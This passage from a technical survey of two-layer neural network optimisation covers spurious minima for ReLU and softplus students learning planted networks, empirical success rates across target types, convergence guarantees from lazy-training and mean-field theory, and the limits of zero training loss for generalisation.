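A small change to the architecture has a stronger effect than width in this setting. Zimmermann and colleagues add a learned linear function of the input to both the student's output and the planted output. This linear term absorbs the second part of the loss, so the student's units no longer have to tilt to correct a linear error. They prove that if k ≥ k*, the planted vectors lie in a common plane and the planted output weights are positive, then every local minimum with non-negative student output weights has zero loss. They conjecture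 the same for planted vectors in any number of dimensions. Their finite-sample result covers only minima that are the lowest point within a ball of fixed radius.

### What carries over to softplus

The results about activation regions depend on ReLU's constant slope on either side of the kink. A softplus unit's slope changes continuously, so there are no regions, and for generic inputs with enough hidden weights the rank-deficient settings have zero volume. Softplus networks also generally lack the spurious minimum at the best linear fit. In a ReLU network, that minimum relies on units that stay exactly linear under small changes, but a single softplus unit with non-zero hidden weights is always curved. Two softplus units with opposite hidden weights, biases and output weights add up to an exactly linear function, because φ(z) − φ(−z) = z. For most labels, however, a small change to one of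 the two output weights lowers the loss, so the point is not a minimum. Softplus also has no exactly flat side, so an inactive unit keeps a small gradient.

Anti-aligned units do not depend on ReLU's kink. Softplus satisfies the same identity as ReLU for every value of b, so a reversed softplus unit also errs only by a linear function. Softplus and ReLU outputs differ by at most (log 2)/b. Each of Safran and Shamir's verified minima is the centre of a sphere on which the loss is strictly higher, and this remains true if the loss changes by a small enough amount everywhere. For large enough b, softplus students of 6 to 20 units therefore also have spurious minima when learning from orthonormal softplus networks of the same size. The argument does not show whether b = 10, the value in the 100-sample experiments, is large enough.

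Experiments with other activations fit this explanation. Huang and colleagues found anti-aligned units with leaky ReLU, which satisfies a similar identity, but not with erf, a smooth step function. Reversing an erf unit flips the sign of its output, and the resulting error is far from linear. The erf students still stopped at local minima, but these were of a different kind.

The planar example may become a saddle in wide softplus networks, even when the corresponding minimum of the three-unit network survives. When a ReLU unit is split into copies, lengthening one copy and shortening another by the same amount leaves the network's output unchanged, so only rotating the copies can lower the loss. With softplus, these length changes also affect the loss, and to second order their effect has the sign of v E[r φ″(w·x)(w·x)²], where w and v are the unit's weights before splitting. This quantity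 is small when b is large, but it can be negative, in which case giving the copies different lengths could lower the loss.

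## Success rates for easy and hard target networks

The orthonormal planted networks of Safran and Shamir are one kind of target, and others of the same size can be much easier or harder to learn. Sandbrink and colleagues measured how much the target matters by training students of exactly the planted width, with either two inputs and 2, 4, 8 or 16 hidden units, or four hidden units and 2, 4, 8 or 16 inputs. Every hidden unit had a bias, and the output had an added constant. For each setting they drew ten planted networks, generated labels for 10,000 Gaussian inputs, and trained 50 students per planted network from different random starts. The largest student has 73 parameters, so all the students have far fewer parameters than samples.

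A numerical solver first followed the gradient flow for up to two hours, then a second-order optimiser, which also uses the curvature of the loss, ran for up to two more. Brea, Martinelli and colleagues (2023), whose *MLPGradientFlow* software was used here, found such optimisers preferable for locating minima accurately. A run counted as successful if its final loss was below 10⁻¹⁸. For four units and two inputs, Sandbrink and colleagues found a wide gap between the losses above and below this threshold, so its exact value matters little in that case.

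### Three kinds of planted network

The planted networks came from three distributions:

- **Maximally dissimilar:** the hidden weight vectors point in directions as different as possible, half the output weights are +1 and half are −1, and the biases are random.
- **Standard:** the hidden weights are independent Gaussians, and there are no biases. The output weights are random (±1 according to the main text, Gaussian according to the appendix).
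- **Minimally dissimilar:** all hidden weight vectors lie within 22.5° of a common direction, all output weights are +1, and the biases are evenly spaced between −0.5 and 0.5.

Sandbrink and colleagues chose the two extremes so that random students would start as close to the planted network as possible, or as far from it as possible. They measure closeness by adding up the products of the weights of paired student and planted units, using the pairing that gives the largest sum. For two planted unit vectors in the plane at an angle θ, the hidden weights alone give an expected similarity proportional to sin(θ/2). When the planted vectors coincide, swapping the two student units changes nothing, so the best pairing is no better than a random one. The choice of pairing helps most when the vectors point in opposite directions.

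Each cell in the table lists the percentage of completed runs that reached the global minimum for the maximally dissimilar, standard and minimally dissimilar networks, in that order.

| Hidden units, inputs | ReLU | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units, 2 inputs | 72 / 67 / 52 | 89 / 77 / 54 | 99 / 99 / 95 |
| 4 units, 2 inputs | 65 / 48 / 31 | 80 / 30 / 9 | 82 / 67 / 38 |
| 8 units, 2 inputs | 50 / 27 / 8 | 34 / 9 / 0 | 54 / 23 / 6 |
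| 16 units, 2 inputs | 3 / 10 / 1 | 0 / 0.4 / 0 | 0 / 0.5 / 0 |
| 4 units, 4 inputs | 81 / 74 / 54 | 89 / 66 / 39 | 99 / 95 / 91 |
| 4 units, 8 inputs | 82 / 79 / 63 | 91 / 77 / 34 | 98 / 98 / 94 |
| 4 units, 16 inputs | 73 / 63 / 48 | 87 / 66 / 15 | 96 / 95 / 95 |

Larger planted networks are harder to learn, and going from two inputs to four makes learning easier in every column. The kind of planted network matters as much. With four softplus units and two inputs, the success rate is 80, 30 or 9 per cent depending on where the target comes from, even though the architecture, inputs and training procedure are the same. Planted networks of the same kind also differ in difficulty.

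The share of runs that end in a spurious minimum therefore depends not only on the architecture but also on the optimiser and the distribution of targets, starting weights and inputs. So do thresholds such as the one for planted softplus networks with 100 samples. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues used Gaussian hidden weights and output weights of one, and a different choice could have moved their threshold. Their requirement that all ten starts succeed also magnifies such differences.

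### Unfinished runs and uncertain counts

The percentages leave out runs that produced no output file within the time limit. Few runs are missing in most settings, but with 16 ReLU units and two inputs, only 267 of the 1,500 runs on maximally dissimilar networks finished, and eight of them succeeded. Depending on how the missing runs would have ended, the success rate over all 1,500 could be anywhere from 0.5 to 83 per cent. The row for 16 units therefore cannot be used to rank the three kinds of network. The percentages do include runs that produced a file without converging, so some of the failures may just have been slow.

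Ten planted networks with 50 starts each make 500 runs per cell, but the paper's table starts from 1,500. With 16 inputs, between 1,000 and 1,026 runs finished in each of the nine cells, as one would expect if each cell combined three batches of 500 and one batch almost never finished. The batches might be students of different widths, in which case the percentages would partly reflect extra width. This is a guess, though, and according to the table all students have the planted width.

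Sandbrink and colleagues tested the setting with four units and two inputs twice and describe the two experiments as independent. Their success counts never differ by more than five out of 1,500, whereas new random starts would typically change them by about 20. The second experiment probably reused the same planted networks and starting weights and so adds no evidence. The paper's error bars treat every training run as a separate observation, but the runs cover only ten planted networks, so the error bars understate the uncertainty about the whole distribution of targets.

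### Units pushed outside the data

Sandbrink and colleagues divide failed runs of ReLU students into two classes by where the kinks of the hidden units lie. A unit with hidden weights w and bias b switches on or off at a signed distance −b/|w| from the origin, measured along w. The unit is in bounds if there are samples on both sides of this kink. Otherwise it is out of bounds, and is either dead (inactive on every sample) or linear (active on every sample). A dead unit receives no gradient, so it stays dead. A linear unit can contribute only a linear function, as in the spurious minima that ReLU networks have at every width.

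Sandbrink and colleagues used a single unit to study how units move outside the range of the data. They first considered an idealised case with infinitely many Gaussian inputs and an output weight that always takes its optimal value. The loss then depends only on the position of the kink and the angle between the student and planted vectors, and it has no spurious minimum. If the starting angle is large, however, the kink moves far out before it comes back. With a finite sample, the kink can pass the last data point and stay there, leaving the unit out of bounds. In ordinary gradient flow on finite data, students that started at a large angle did end out of bounds, and no student that started with the wrong output sign succeeded.

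The conservation law for ReLU units explains this last result. With a bias, gradient flow keeps v² − |w|² − b² constant, where v is the output weight. In the experiment |v| and |w| both started at 0.1 and b at zero, so the constant is zero. The output weight could therefore change sign only by passing through a point where w and b are also zero. Gradient flow cannot reach that point in finite time, so a student that started with the wrong sign could not succeed.

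Sandbrink and colleagues derive a condition, involving the sign of a linear unit's output weight, that determines whether the unit drifts back into the data or away from it. They conclude that a unit with the wrong sign can be stuck at a true local minimum. The condition describes how a unit moves during training, but it cannot show that the end point is a minimum. At any critical point, a linear unit with a non-zero output weight has zero gradient for both w and b, so both sides of the condition are zero.

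### Minima with all units inside the data

At interior minima, the other class, every unit is in bounds but the loss is still positive. To study them, Sandbrink and colleagues reduced a network with two ReLU units and two inputs to two variables. They dropped the biases and again assumed that there are infinitely many Gaussian inputs and that the output weights are always optimal. The lengths of the student's weight vectors then do not matter, because the output weights can compensate for a change in length. The two remaining variables are the vectors' angles θ₁ and θ₂, measured from the first planted vector. The second planted vector lies at an angle θ*.

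In the formula for the average product of two ReLU units, write F(δ) for (1/π)(sin δ + (π − δ) cos δ), where δ is the angle between their weight vectors. Let v₁* and v₂* be the planted output weights and define the overlap of a student unit at angle θ with the planted function as

p(θ) = v₁* F(θ) + v₂* F(θ − θ*),

where F takes the size of the angle between the two vectors. Writing F₁₂ for F(θ₁ − θ₂), the loss is

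L(θ₁, θ₂) = ¼ [E₀ − (p(θ₁)² + p(θ₂)² − 2F₁₂ p(θ₁) p(θ₂)) / (1 − F₁₂²)],

where E₀ = v₁*² + v₂*² + 2v₁*v₂* F(θ*). The fraction is the part of the planted function that the best combination of the two student units can reproduce.

Sandbrink and colleagues trained the student network from 100 starting points for each of 16 values of the angle θ*. When the planted output weights had the same sign, every run reached the global minimum. When they had opposite signs, at every angle some runs got trapped with both student units aligned to the same planted unit, leaving the other unmatched.

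A calculation with a single student unit suggests why. On its own, the unit moves to a peak of p(θ)². If the planted vectors are perpendicular and their output weights have the same sign, the only peak is midway between them, and a unit there captures 87 per cent of the target's mean square. Both student units can approach this point from any start and then separate. If the signs are opposite, there are two peaks, each about 23° from a planted vector, on the side away from the other planted vector. A unit at either peak captures only 45 per cent, and two student units that start on the same side can end up at the same peak.

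In ordinary training on a finite sample, by contrast, pairs of planted units with equal signs had a slightly lower success rate than pairs with opposite signs. Training on finite data has two problems that the idealised case does not. Units can move past the edge of the data, and output weights that start with the wrong sign need time to correct it. These problems affect planted networks with equal signs most, because when both planted units are positive, a negative student unit has nothing to match. A four-unit student starts with all output weights positive in one case out of 16, and with two of each sign in six out of 16.

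The effect of the angle between the planted vectors is less clear. For opposite signs, the basins around the spurious minima shrink as the angle grows in the idealised calculation. For finite data, the main text reports that more runs get trapped at larger angles, while the appendix reports that the success rate roughly increases with the angle.

In the larger networks, students of maximally dissimilar planted networks had fewer units out of bounds but ended in interior minima more often. To separate the effect of directions from that of signs, Sandbrink and colleagues also tested spread-out planted vectors with equal signs and bunched vectors with mixed signs. Both had success rates only slightly above those of the minimally dissimilar networks, so an easy target needs diversity in both directions and signs. Equal signs mostly drove units out of bounds, and mixed signs mostly led to interior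 minima. The initial similarity between student and planted network predicted success and out-of-bounds failures better than chance, but not interior minima.

This classification leaves out the channels to infinity that Martinelli and colleagues found, in which pairs of output weights diverge. A failed run in such a channel would look like an interior minimum. Sandbrink and colleagues did check the Hessian for failed runs, and called an end point a strict minimum only if the smallest eigenvalue exceeded 10⁻⁵. No ReLU network can pass this test at a minimum, because scaling a neuron's hidden weights up and its output weights down by the same factor leaves the network's function unchanged, so the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue.

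### Faster output weights and slower biases

The idealised results suggested giving the weights different learning rates. Sandbrink and colleagues made the output weights and output constant learn ten times as fast and the hidden biases ten times as slowly. The success rate rose for all three kinds of planted network, mainly because fewer units left the data. The opposite change lowered the success rate. Replacing gradient flow with Adam did not help with four units and two inputs.

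The conservation law gives one reason why the faster output weights help. If they learn κ times as fast as the hidden weights, and the biases start at zero, a unit's output weight v can never change sign if v²/κ exceeds |w|² at the start, where w is the unit's hidden weight vector. With Gaussian Glorot initialisation, four hidden units and two inputs, this condition holds for about a third of the units at κ = 1 and about one in twenty at κ = 10. At κ = 10, most units that start with the wrong sign can therefore change it, though they may not.

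Marion and Berthier (2023), in *Leveraging the two-timescale regime to demonstrate convergence of neural networks*, proved that this approach can succeed with a moderate number of units. Their network has one input, sigmoid-like units with fixed steepness and trainable positions, and a piecewise constant target. If the output weights learn fast enough, gradient flow gets arbitrarily close to the target with a probability chosen in advance. For a target with four equally long pieces and 95 per cent probability, the theorem requires about 200 units, although four could represent the target. In their experiments, stochastic gradient descent could fail when the two layers learned at similar speeds.

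For high-dimensional inputs, the theory is less complete. In *Singular perturbations and hierarchical learning in two-layer neural networks*, Gerbelot and Mourrat (2026) studied infinitely wide networks whose output weights train faster than their hidden weights, with a target that depends on a single direction of the input. They proved that training learns the constant part of the target first and then the linear part. They analysed only the beginning of the quadratic stage, so their results do not settle whether training reaches the global minimum.

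### Extra width for hard targets

Extra width can help by raising the chance that at least one student unit moves to each planted unit. In *Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow*, Şimşek, Bendjeddou and Hsu (2024) studied a simple model that replaces the squared loss with a correlation loss, under which student units do not interact. If the planted vectors are perpendicular, each student unit moves to the planted vector nearest to it at the start, so training finds all planted units only if each of them is nearest to at least one student unit. With four planted units, this happens in 9 per cent of starts for four student units, 62 per cent for eight and 96 per cent for 16. The squared loss makes student units repel each other, which helps to spread them over the planted units.

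In the same model, extra width does not help if the planted vectors are too similar. Suppose every pair of the k* planted vectors has the same dot product β, and the activation is the cubic Hermite polynomial z³ − 3z, up to scaling. The average direction of the planted vectors is a local minimum for a student unit once β exceeds 1/(k* + 1). For four planted units, this happens when the angles between the planted vectors are below about 78°. The minimally dissimilar networks have much smaller angles, at most 45°, but the threshold may not apply to the squared loss.

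In *Expand-and-Cluster*, Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2023) tested extra width on 150 planted networks designed to be hard. These had 2, 4 or 8 hidden units and between 2 and 32 inputs, and many of their units switched on along parallel lines or planes, which produced checkerboard-like targets. The activation was the sum of a softplus and a steep sigmoid, and the data set had 30,000 samples, more than any student had parameters. Students of the planted width often got stuck at a high loss, especially when the planted network had many units per input. For one planted network with four units and 16 inputs, only two of 1,024 students of equal width reproduced the target, compared with 72 of 128 students that were eight times as wide.

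The wide students succeeded in 56 per cent of runs, against 0.2 per cent for the narrow ones. Eight narrow students have about as many parameters in total as one wide student, but at least one of the eight would succeed only 1.6 per cent of the time. The wide student's advantage evidently comes from more than having the equivalent of eight narrow attempts.

Sandbrink and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence that students with twice the planted width rarely match some targets. But the wider students trained on the hardest targets had not converged when they reached the training limit. In a longer test with eight planted units and two inputs, the loss was still falling slowly after more than a day of computation. Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues expect that students with eight times the planted width could learn even the hardest targets with enough time.

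## Guarantees that gradient descent reaches zero training loss

For some networks, researchers have proved that gradient descent reaches the global minimum with high probability. Most of these proofs show that a zero-loss solution lies so close to the random initialisation that training reaches it without encountering a spurious minimum. They do not rule out spurious minima elsewhere.

### The convergence rate

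Gradient flow changes the weights at the rate −∇L = −(1/n) J r, and a small change δ in the weights changes the predictions by Jᵀδ. The residual therefore follows

dr/dt = −(1/n) K r, with K = JᵀJ.

The n-by-n matrix K is the neural tangent kernel. Its entry for two samples is the inner product of the derivatives of their predictions, so it measures how much a gradient step on one sample changes the prediction on the other. Its smallest eigenvalue is σ², where σ is the smallest singular value of J. Gradient flow lowers the loss at the rate |∇L|², which is at least (2σ²/n) L by the earlier bound on the gradient. As long as the smallest singular value stays at or above σ, the loss thus falls at least exponentially:

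L(t) ≤ L(0) exp(−2σ²t/n).

*Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) gives the same bound in terms of the smallest eigenvalue of K. The bound adds a convergence rate to the rank argument, which only shows that training cannot stop at a positive loss where J has rank n. With finite steps, the step size can be at most about n/s², where s is the largest singular value of J, so reducing the loss by a factor of e takes about s²/(2σ²) steps.

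The rate does not depend on the labels, so the bound holds for random labels as well as planted ones. The hard part is showing that σ does not shrink during training.

### Lazy training

The same bound limits how far the weights can move. The weights move at speed |Jr|/n, while |r| falls at the rate |Jr|²/(n|r|), which is at least σ|Jr|/n because |Jr| ≥ σ|r|. Each unit of distance the weights travel therefore lowers |r| by at least σ, so their whole path is at most |r(0)|/σ long.

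Let σ₀ be the smallest singular value at the start, and suppose that J changes by at most β per unit of distance. Within a distance σ₀/(2β) of the start, the smallest singular value is still at least σ₀/2, so the path inside this ball is no longer than 2|r(0)|/σ₀. Gradient flow never leaves the ball if

4β |r(0)| < σ₀².

The loss then falls exponentially to zero. J has rank n throughout the ball, so the ball contains no spurious minimum. There may be many outside it, but training never leaves the ball. *Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks* (Song, Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of this argument for general models and extends it to gradient descent. Its condition is stricter by the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value.

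If J barely changes along the gradient descent path, the predictions are almost linear in the weights and training resembles linear regression. Researchers call this lazy training. In the infinite-width limit, with output weights of size 1/√k, K stays constant during training.

A rough estimate shows how the condition depends on the size of the network. Suppose that the inputs have length one, the hidden weights start as standard Gaussians, the labels are of order one, and training changes only the hidden weights. Let the output weights be ±α/√k. For random inputs, with n at most a small multiple of d² and kd sufficiently above n, the quantities have these orders of magnitude:

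- σ₀ is about α.
- β is about α√(n/(kd)), because a change in one unit's slope counts only in proportion to its output weight.
- |r(0)| is about √n, provided that the starting predictions are not much larger than the labels.

The condition then becomes α ≳ n/√(kd), or kd ≳ n² for the usual scale α = 1. The weights move a distance of about √n, while the initial weight matrix has norm √(kd). With n = 100 and kd = n², the distance is about a tenth of the initial norm. With kd close to n, it is about equal to the initial norm, and there is no reason to expect J to stay close to its starting value.

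### From n⁶ to n^(3/2)

*Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Poczós and colleagues, 2018) gave an early proof for ReLU units with fixed output weights of ±1/√k, but it required enormous networks. Because the slope of a ReLU unit jumps, J has no finite β, so the proof tracks activation patterns instead. A unit that moves by at most R can switch on or off for a sample only if |w·x| was below R at the start, which has probability less than R. Each entry of K is an average over the units, so its expected change is at most 2R, and the expected total change over all n² entries is at most 2n²R. For this total to be small compared with λ₀ with probability 1 − δ, R must be of order δλ₀/n², where λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the expected K at the start.

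Each unit moves by at most about n/(λ₀√(δk)), since its gradient contains the factor 1/√k. Comparing the two distances gives the width in the theorem, a constant times n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³). In the normalisation used here, the squared error then falls at least as fast as exp(−λ₀t/n). The theorem covers any bounded labels and any inputs of length one, provided no two inputs are parallel. For 100 samples, n⁶ is a trillion. Since λ₀ cannot exceed ½, the width for a 5 per cent failure probability is more than 10¹⁷ hidden units times the unknown constant.

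Oymak and Soltanolkotabi replaced the bound on the width with one on the number of weights, kd. For softplus units and n random inputs on the unit sphere, with n between d and a constant times d², their theorem requires √(kd) ≥ Cn for some constant C. As in the estimate above, training moves only the hidden weights, which stay within a distance of order √n of their starting values. Each step multiplies the loss by at most 1 − cd/n, so reaching a given accuracy takes at most on the order of n/d steps.

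This theorem has three limitations:

- The failure probability depends on n and d but not on the width, so more units do not make the guarantee safer. One of its terms is (2n + 1)e^(−γd) with an unspecified constant γ. For n = 100 and d = 10, this term alone exceeds one unless γ is above 0.53.
- The general version contains the average of gφ′(g) over a standard Gaussian variable g. This is zero for the sigmoid, so the bound becomes infinite. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi indicate that higher-order terms can replace this average.
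- For ReLU, the requirement rises to kd of order n⁴/d².

Song and colleagues train both layers from a standard random start and need about n^(3/2) parameters for their guarantee, up to logarithmic factors. Their proof uses the part of J for the output weights, which can have rank n only if k ≥ n. With ten inputs and 100 samples, n^(3/2) parameters give 100 hidden units, one per sample. The loss already has no spurious valleys at that width, so their result adds a proof that gradient descent follows a path to zero loss.

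Song and colleagues' proof also assumes that the output weights stay bounded throughout training. According to Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026), in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, the supplement to Song and colleagues' paper drops this assumption and arrives at n^(5/3), which Tsipory and colleagues describe as a width in their main text and as a number of parameters in a footnote. Song and colleagues also require φ(0) = 0, which is false for softplus and the sigmoid, though they suspect that this condition is only a convenience.

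The last column of the table gives the value of each requirement for 100 samples in ten dimensions, with all constants, logarithms and probabilities set to one. These values show how the bounds compare, but they are not the sizes that the theorems guarantee.

| Result | Activation | Trained weights | Requirement | Hidden units for n = 100, d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | ReLU | Hidden | k ≥ n⁶ | 10¹² |
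| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | ReLU | Hidden | kd ≥ n⁴/d² | 100,000 |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | Softplus | Hidden | kd ≥ n² | 1,000 |
| Song and colleagues, bounded output weights | Smooth, φ(0) = 0 | Both layers | kd ≥ n^(3/2) | 100 |
| Song and colleagues, without that assumption | Smooth, φ(0) = 0 | Both layers | kd ≥ n^(5/3) | 215 |
| Planted softplus experiment | Softplus | Both layers | None (observed) | 13 |

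Comparisons of these bounds often mix widths with parameter counts. Song and colleagues, for example, compare their own bound of n^(3/2), which is a number of parameters, with Du and colleagues' n⁶, which is a width. They also attribute the n² bound of Oymak and Soltanolkotabi to ReLU networks, although that bound is for smooth activations.

### Close to one parameter per sample

At the start of training, J can be well conditioned with far fewer weights than these theorems need. Bombari, Amani and Mondelli (2022) proved this for deep networks with smooth activations, including the sigmoid, in *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization*. Others had already bounded the smallest eigenvalue of K for one hidden layer. Their result requires the number of weights between the last two hidden layers to grow faster than n log⁸n. This growth is optimal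 up to logarithms, because K is singular when there are fewer parameters than samples. But the logarithms are large enough that, with constants set to one, n log⁸n is smaller than n² only above about 2 × 10¹¹ samples.

A well-conditioned Jacobian J at initialisation is not enough to prove convergence. For α = 1 and kd near n, the estimate of 4β|r(0)| exceeds σ₀² by a factor of order √n, so the weights may leave the region where J is known to be well conditioned. Bombari and colleagues prove that gradient descent converges, but for a suitably chosen initialisation.

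The estimate suggests that the choice of initialisation can help. If the units start in pairs with equal hidden weights and opposite output weights, all predictions start at zero, so the output scale α can be large without increasing the initial residual. When kd is a constant multiple of n, α of order √n satisfies the condition, so output weights about ten times the usual size would suffice for 100 samples. This initialisation makes training lazy by design, and it differs from those used in the experiments.

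The planted softplus runs all succeeded, but they were not lazy in this sense, so lazy training does not explain their success. With 13 units and ten inputs, the initial residual has a norm of about 60 and σ₀² is at most about 70, so the condition requires J to change by less than 0.3 per unit of distance. Moving a single hidden weight vector by its typical length of about one switches that unit on or off for roughly a quarter of the samples and changes J by more than 3. The condition therefore fails by a factor of ten or more.

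Tsipory and colleagues do not require the weights to stay near their initial values. They add random noise of temperature T to gradient flow, together with a matching weight decay. The long-run distribution of the weights is then the initial Gaussian distribution multiplied by a factor proportional to exp(−L/T). As a result, an event with initial probability P has probability at most about P^(cT) at any later time, for a constant c. The initial probability that J is badly conditioned is at most exp(−c′k/(n log n)), for another constant c′, so this remains unlikely during training if k is much larger than n/T, up to logarithms.

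The noise also keeps the expected loss above a floor of order nT. Making this floor small requires T below 1/n, and the width must then be of order n², or 10,000 units for 100 samples. If the noise is turned off after a suitable time, gradient flow reaches zero loss with probability tending to one, provided d is small compared with √n. In the experiments, the direction of J changed substantially from its starting value. The theorem assumes a bounded activation with φ(0) = 0, so it covers tanh but not softplus.

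The proof therefore needs more units than Song and colleagues' proof, which Tsipory and colleagues still cite in October 2026 as the standard of comparison for one hidden layer. When both layers of a smooth network are trained from an ordinary random start on arbitrary labels, the best of these bounds is n^(3/2) parameters with the boundedness assumption and n^(5/3) without it. Both are far more than the 1.1 to 1.3 parameters per sample at which small softplus networks begin to succeed.

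### Starting close to the planted weights

The condition 4β|r(0)| < σ₀² can also hold because the initial residual is small. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues proved a local convergence theorem of this kind for planted networks, with both layers trained. The student has the same number of hidden units as the planted network, k ≥ d, and the inputs are Gaussian. Let W* and v* be the planted hidden and output weights, and let s₁ and s₂ be the smallest and largest singular values of W*. For softplus, the number of samples must satisfy

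d ≤ n ≤ c₀ (s₁⁴/s₂⁸) d²

for a small constant c₀, and the initial hidden weights W₀ must satisfy

|W₀ − W*| ≤ C₀ (s₁³/s₂) d^(5/2)/(n^(3/2) k),

where |·| is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Every output weight must also be within a distance of v* that is smaller by a further factor of √k. The loss then shrinks by a factor of at most 1 − cαd/n per step, where the step size α can be up to order 1/k. The probability of success over the random inputs is at least 1 − 1/n − 2n exp(−b√d), for another constant b.

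The theorem differs for softplus and the sigmoid because their average curvature under Gaussian inputs is positive for softplus, which is strictly convex, and zero for the sigmoid, whose curvature is an odd function. For the sigmoid, the same result holds with s₁ replaced by one.

Soltanolkotabi and colleagues describe this as convergence to the planted model, but the theorem bounds only the loss. When parameters outnumber samples, training can end at another zero-loss solution near the initial weights.

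The theorem's starting condition is so strict that, in practice, random starts never meet it. Even for the most favourable planted network, with ten orthonormal weight vectors in ten dimensions (so s₁ = s₂ = 1), the initial hidden weights must lie within about 0.03 of the planted ones when n = 100 and C₀ = 1. A random start is typically about 4.5 away, and it satisfies the condition with probability below 10⁻¹⁹⁰, even if the planted units can be matched in any order. Meeting the condition would in practice require already knowing the planted weights or using another algorithm to find them approximately.

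The planted networks in the experiments do not meet the condition on n either. With 13 units and ten inputs, their singular values range from roughly 0.14 to 2.1, and s₁⁴/s₂⁸ is about 10⁻⁶, so no number of samples satisfies both limits when c₀ is small.

*A Local Convergence Theory for Mildly Over-Parameterized Two-Layer Neural Network* (2021) proves local convergence for student networks with extra width, provided the initial loss is low. Neither the loss threshold nor the convergence rate depends on the number of student units. Adding units therefore does not prevent convergence near the solution, but it does not extend the guarantee to higher initial losses.

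### Infinitely wide networks

Lazy training depends on output weights of size 1/√k. If they have size 1/k instead, the estimate above requires d to be at least of order n² at any width, so adding hidden units never makes training lazy. Each hidden unit then moves by an amount that does not vanish as the network grows.

Chizat and Bach analysed this case in 2018. They described an infinitely wide network by the distribution of its units' weights (v, w). The predictions are linear in this distribution, so the loss is convex in it, although it isn't convex in the individual weights. Let g(w) be the average over the data of the prediction error times φ(w·x). Under gradient flow, every unit follows

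dv/dt = −g(w) and dw/dt = −v∇g(w).

Suppose the distribution approaches a limit that is not a global minimum. Then g is not zero everywhere, so there are units with v g(w) < 0. For these units v² grows, since its rate of change is −2v g(w). If a region of such units stays where −v g(w) exceeds some positive constant, their output weights grow without bound. A starting distribution that covers all possible weights always puts some units in this region. Their growth contradicts the assumption that the distribution converges, so the limit must be a global minimum.

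The hard step is proving that such a region exists. Chizat and Bach did this for activations that scale exactly with their input, like ReLU, and for bounded activations such as the sigmoid. Petit, Poon and Peyré corrected the proof for bounded activations in *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (May 2026) and constructed new regions for others, including softplus and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. The table lists their results for one-hidden-layer networks.

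| Activations | Data | Main extra assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, tanh | Continuous density | A value of g, other than zero, at which its gradient never vanishes |
| Softplus, GELU | Density | The same kind of condition on the limit of g for large weights |
| Softplus, sigmoid, tanh, GELU | Any, including finite samples | A non-degenerate local maximum of g² |

Only the last row applies to the empirical loss, and its assumption must hold for every distribution of weights that is not a global minimum. It can fail even for tiny data sets. In the three-point softplus example, the errors at the constant fit are 1, −2 and 1, so for a unit with weight w and bias b,

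g(w, b) = ⅓ [φ(b − w) − 2φ(b) + φ(b + w)].

This is zero at w = 0 and increases with |w|, so g² has no local maximum and the theorem does not apply. Its conclusion probably still holds in this case. For units with a negative output weight and a large hidden weight, both weights keep growing in magnitude while the bias moves towards zero, so these units form the kind of region the proof needs. A finite network may start with no such unit, which is consistent with this example's positive failure probability at every finite width.

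All these theorems assume convergence. Petit and colleagues assume, without proving it, that the distribution of weights approaches a limit and that the average squared weight approaches that of the limit. Their theorem does not cover a run whose average squared weight grows without bound.

The result for finite networks also requires this condition. Over any fixed time, a sufficiently wide network stays close to the infinite one, so its loss comes within any chosen ε of the lowest value attainable at infinite width. Gradient flow never increases the loss, so it stays within ε of that value. The theorem gives no formula for the required width, not even a power of n, and does not guarantee that the loss reaches zero at a fixed width.

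## What zero training loss implies for accuracy on new data

A student with zero training loss reproduces its n labels, but its test error, the expected squared error on new inputs from the same distribution, can still be anything from zero to very large. For example, Madden and Thrampoulidis's capacity theorem shows that 40 softplus units with biases can fit any labels on 200 generic inputs in ten dimensions. Suppose 100 of these inputs form the training set and the other 100 are given wrong labels. Then, for any margin, some setting of the 40 units has zero training loss and is wrong by at least that margin on each of the other 100 inputs.

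A guarantee that training reaches zero loss does not ensure accuracy on new data. The rank argument and the lazy-training theorems hold for all labels, and gradient descent can fit even random labels, which no network can predict on new inputs. A useful bound on the test error therefore requires an assumption about the labels, and usually requires knowing which zero-loss solution training reaches.

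The converse fails too, since networks at Safran and Shamir's spurious minima still approximate the target closely.

### When the planted quadratic network is the only exact fit

A student with quadratic units computes xᵀAx. It fits every training label from the planted matrix A* exactly when D = A − A* satisfies x_iᵀDx_i = 0 for every sample. These are n linear equations in the d(d+1)/2 free entries of the symmetric matrix D, so with ten inputs and 40 samples, at least 15 dimensions of solutions remain. A student with at least ten output weights of each sign can produce any symmetric matrix, so it can add an arbitrarily large multiple of any nonzero solution D to A*. The training loss stays at zero while the test error grows without limit. For such a student, zero loss determines the function only when there are at least 55 samples.

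Fewer samples suffice if all output weights are positive, because A is then positive semidefinite. In the extreme case, the planted function is zero everywhere, so fitting each sample exactly requires x_iᵀAx_i = 0, which implies Ax_i = 0 because A is positive semidefinite. Ten samples in general position then force A = 0, although A has 55 free entries.

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues extended this count to planted networks with k* units, for students with at least d units, equal positive output weights and Gaussian inputs. Only the k* planted directions can make D negative, so D has at most k* negative eigenvalues. After diagonalising the part of D without negative eigenvalues, d − k* diagonal entries remain there, along with k*(d − k*) + k*(k*+1)/2 entries elsewhere. The total is the number of samples at which they expect the planted network to become the only exact fit:

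n = d(k* + 1) − k*(k* + 1)/2 for k* < d, and n = d(d + 1)/2 for k* ≥ d.

A ten-unit student with ten inputs has 100 hidden weights, so it is over-parameterised with 19 samples for one planted unit, 27 for two, 40 for four and 55 for nine or more. At each of these sample sizes, the planted function is still its only exact fit.

The formula is proved only for k* = 1 and large d. If n/d is below 2, other exact fits exist with probability tending to one. Above 2, the probability that the planted network is the only exact fit stays positive, but it is not shown to approach one. For larger k*, the formula rests on the count above and on simulations with 4, 8 and 16 inputs.

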